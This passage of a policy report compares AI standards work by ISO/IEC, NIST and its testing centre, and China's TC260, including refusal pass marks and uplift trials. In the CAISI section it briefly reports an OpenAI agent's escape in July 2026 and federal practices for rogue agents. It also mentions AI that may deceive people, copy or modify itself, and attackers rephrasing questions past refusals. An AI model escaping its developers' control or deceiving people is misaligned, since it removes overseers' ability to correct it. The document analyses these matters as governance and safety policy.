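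SC 42's projects on testing are more relevant to frontier models. Its ISO/IEC 42119 series includes a part on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and another on evaluating systems that answer text prompts with text. These parts could standardize how testers run and record their work, but could not settle when a model is too dangerous to release. SC 42 usually takes about three years to complete a standard, so one started in early 2025 would be published in early 2028.

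### NIST's framework and its generative AI profile

The United States has relied mainly on voluntary guidance from NIST, its national standards institute. In January 2021, Congress passed a law that required NIST to write an AI Risk Management Framework within two years. NIST asked for information that July, issued a concept paper in December and released two full drafts in 2022. After receiving comments from more than 240 organisations, it published the framework on 26 January 2023.

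NIST met its deadline almost exactly, at least partly because it could decide for itself how to handle the comments. It also left developers to make the hardest decision, how much risk to accept, since the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

The profile for generative AI was much quicker. President Biden ordered it on 30 October 2023 with a deadline of 270 days, and NIST published it on the last day, 26 July 2024. The profile adapts the framework to twelve risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and false answers stated confidently. It suggests about 200 actions, such as testing a model before release and recording incidents. Loss of control is not one of the twelve risks. Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley built NIST's actions into their own profile in 2025, and included loss of control among the factors that could make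 harm severe or catastrophic.

NIST has found it harder to revise the framework than to write it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and, in his AI Action Plan that July, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. No revised draft had appeared by April 2026, according to ai-era.pages.dev's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*. An agency can change its own text without anyone else's agreement, but an election can change its priorities for reasons unrelated to what models can do.

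### Zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to give standards committees a draft to start from. NIST collects suggestions from anyone interested, publishes a concept paper, writes a draft standard and revises it after further comments. It then offers this "zero draft" to a standards body, which can change it before adoption.

NIST's zero drafts might speed up standards work, since the panel behind UL 4600, the standard for driverless vehicles, finished quickly after starting from a full draft. Zero drafts could also weaken the advantage of companies that arrive at a committee with their internal policy ready to paste in, because a consumer group that can't afford to attend three years of meetings may be able to send NIST five pages of comments.

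The pilot has two topics. One is public documentation of models and datasets. NIST released a first draft in July 2026, 16 months after the project began, and took comments until 16 September. The other is testing, for which NIST published an outline in July 2025 and still had only that outline a year later.

If NIST finished the documentation draft in time for ISO and IEC to start formal work in January 2027, the 44 weeks of formal periods would put publication in November 2027, even with no delays between stages. That would be 32 months after the pilot began, the same time as SC 42's quickest project in the table above, so the first zero draft will probably not save much time overall. Later ones might, since NIST will not have to invent the procedure again.

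For its zero drafts, NIST chose topics it considered mature enough to standardise and that overlapped little with existing projects. The testing draft will focus on general concepts and planning rather than specific methods. This is sensible if the aim is quick agreement, but it speeds up the parts of AI standardisation that were already the easiest.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

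NIST also houses the government's main centre for testing advanced models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". It writes guidance and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, but can't order a company to do anything.

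NIST's list of the centre's work shows a steady output in 2026:

| Month | Document or programme | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January | Draft AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmark tests |
| February | AI 800-3 | Statistical methods for analysing test results |
| February | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Security of agents, and how they work with other systems |
| March | AI 800-4 | Problems in monitoring AI after release |
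| October | Practices for incident readiness | Incidents during training and testing |
| November | Draft SP 2400-801 | Measuring how much AI helps people do something |

These documents came out much faster than an international standard could, but many of them are drafts or reports on open problems. The comment period for AI 800-2 closed on 31 March, and no final version appears to have been published by early December.

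The work on agents mostly aims to get companies to use them with confidence. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the centre will support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because an agent that logs in with an employee's password looks just like the employee. If it deletes a customer database, the company can't tell from the log which of them did it, and can't block the agent without also blocking the employee. By October, NIST had got as far as design principles, set out in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). An identity system would help a company trace a badly behaved agent and cut off its access, but would not prevent the bad behaviour.

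The centre was quickest when responding to an accident, the OpenAI agent's escape in July 2026. By 20 October, NIST and two security agencies, CISA and the NSA, had issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with rogue agents, from preparation to reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). That took three months, compared with 20 months for the first stopgap for broken Wi-Fi encryption. But AI developers lose nothing by ignoring the practices, whereas the Wi-Fi Alliance could refuse to certify a product.

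### Measuring uplift

The November draft may prove the most useful for severe risks. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the centre asks for comments on how to measure uplift, the difference between what people can do with a model and without it.

Benchmarks can't settle whether a model would help a novice make a weapon. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that can't answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them won't necessarily give a novice that help (summarised in Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). To convince policymakers either way, Righetti suggests a randomised trial in which testers give a model to half of a group of novices and see which half does better on a laboratory task.

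Such trials need a lot of people. If a share p of the novices succeeds without the model and a share q succeeds with it, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance. If the model doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%, n is about 430. Testers would have to recruit more than 850 novices and supervise them in a laboratory, and a smaller trial could easily miss a model that doubled the number of successful attackers.

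Agreed methods could still help. If every developer measured the same kind of task with people of similar skill, researchers could combine the results of several small trials. A committee could also require developers to publish the smallest effect their trial could detect, so that nobody mistook a weak trial's failure to find an effect for evidence of safety.

### A centre without much independence

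Despite its publications, the centre has shaky finances and leadership. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart spends, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and by November the centre still had no permanent head.

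Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three of the agency's senior officials will answer to two of the president's advisers. An official told The Information that the change would bring the agency closer to White House decisions on AI. This could bring it more money and attention. Critics told the Associated Press that the change could also let politicians soften the agency's findings to please the industry.

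The centre has also become less open. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing, but its assessments of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, are easy to find. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad as part of the centre's job. It also directs the centre toward "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control isn't among its examples, although the October practices deal with agents that escape their developers' control.

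### China's route from technical document to national standard

In July 2023 China issued interim rules for generative AI services. Companies whose services could influence public opinion had to assess the services' safety and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Because the rules did not define a good assessment, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote a text defining one.

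| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | The government issues its interim rules |
| October 2023 | TC260 publishes a draft technical document |
| 29 February 2024 | TC260 publishes the final document |
| 2024 | A draft national standard goes out for comment |
| 25 April 2025 | The standards authorities issue the national standard, GB/T 45654 |
| 30 June 2025 | TC260 uploads the text |
| 1 November 2025 | The standard takes effect |

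TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, and its drafters come from state research institutes, universities and technology companies. The payments company Ant Group says in AntTech's *China Issues First National Standard on Generative AI Service Security* that it had a key role in the 2024 document. So industry helps write the rules in China too, but the regulator that will use the text has much more say over it than the Commission has over a European standard.

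The final version of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) added an assessment of the supply chain behind a model's hardware and software that was not in the October draft, a natural concern given China's dependence on foreign chips. The drafters of the national standard then used this document as their starting point, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents.

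### Pass marks for a chatbot

The 2024 document contains something that European and international committees have avoided, a set of pass marks for the behaviour of a language model. The company prepares lists of test questions and then samples from them:

| Test | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | At least 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
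| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The full list must contain at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Eight of these risks concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Others concern discrimination, business secrets, privacy and inaccurate answers. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and avoid any training data source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.

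Without the limit on refusals, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything remotely political. The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture, so the model has to discuss these subjects in an approved way.

A company submits its assessment when it registers a service. The document also gives regulators "a reference for judging the safety levels" of services, according to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials test a model with their own questions before approving it, which makes it harder for a company to pass by writing easy questions. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered, according to the regulator.

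China's national standard is formally optional. The "T" in its catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), marks it as recommended. But a company that must register its chatbot before offering it to the public has little reason to risk the regulator's disapproval by using a different method.

### Loss of control and other severe risks in China's texts

The 2024 document mentions the risks that worry frontier researchers, but none of them has its own test or pass mark. It tells companies to watch for long-term dangers, be cautious with AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and pay attention to AI's possible use for malware and biological or chemical weapons.

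TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate document, goes into more detail and lists risks and possible responses. The second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and warned that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Like NIST's framework, it gives companies guidance but sets no test that a model could fail.

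The existing pass marks would not work even if TC260 extended them to these risks. A model can wrongly answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass. This may be tolerable for insults, but one complete answer about growing a dangerous virus could be enough to cause a disaster. Attackers would also rephrase a question until the model answered, whereas the test questions come from a prepared list. The 90% mark suits frequent, individually small harms, which a government worried about public opinion most wants to measure.

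### Is state direction faster?

China's record looks fast beside Europe's, but state direction explains less of the difference than it seems to.

| Text | Measured from | Months to publication | Who settled the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's technical document | Interim rules | 7 | A committee guided by the regulator |
| NIST's generative AI profile | President's order | 9 | NIST |
| EU code of practice | Opening meeting | 9 | 13 independent chairs |
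| China's national standard | Technical document | 14 | State standards authorities |
| NIST's risk framework | Act of Congress | 25 | NIST |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Project approval | 38 | National bodies, by vote |
| EN 18286 | Commission's first request | 38 | National bodies, by vote |

The texts that were finished quickly each had a small group with the power to complete them and a government that wanted them soon. China met those conditions, and so did the United States and the EU when they skipped a vote of national bodies. China's national standard also built on a finished document. It took effect almost 28 months after the interim rules, and the technology was no easier to describe by then.

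China's real advantage was that it published a provisional text within months, let regulators and companies use it, and only then turned it into a national standard. Companies in the EU had no official text to follow for the AI Act's quality-management duty until EN 18286 came out. The interim outputs in the Commission's reform proposal would bring European practice closer to China's, and they don't require an authoritarian government.

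The Chinese government also set the thresholds, deciding how many unacceptable answers it would tolerate, so a company could calculate whether it complied. The EU has left open who sets its thresholds.

The drawback is that outsiders have little influence over what counts as unacceptable. Commenters had about two weeks to respond to the October 2023 draft, which was not unusually short, since the EU allowed less than three for the third draft of its code of practice. But people in China can safely object to less. A Chinese engineer can argue that 1,000 questions are too few, but is unlikely to argue publicly that criticism of the Communist Party should not count as a safety failure.

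Even finding the text can be hard. TC260 uploaded the national standard two months after the authorities issued it. CSET had still not found a full public copy when it published an overview that includes a translation from November 2025. Its English version of the final standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is dated May 2026.

NIST is much easier to follow. It publishes drafts for free, and anyone can comment on them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, drew on its academics' research into the reliability of agents. More than 400 people took part in NIST's workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Comments on the zero drafts become part of the public record, but the centre said in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated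 Benchmark Evaluations* that it did not plan to publish the comments it received. SC 42 is more closed than either project, since its working documents require an account and most of its finished standards cost money.

Neither openness in the United States nor state control in China has produced a limit on severe risks. The Chinese government could add a strict test for weapons knowledge to its registration process without persuading a committee of rival companies, and the US government could make the centre's uplift methods a condition of federal contracts. Either government could act within months. But if it decided that winning the race with the other mattered more, companies and scientists who disagreed would have no vote they could use to delay the text, and those in China would also risk trouble for disagreeing in public.
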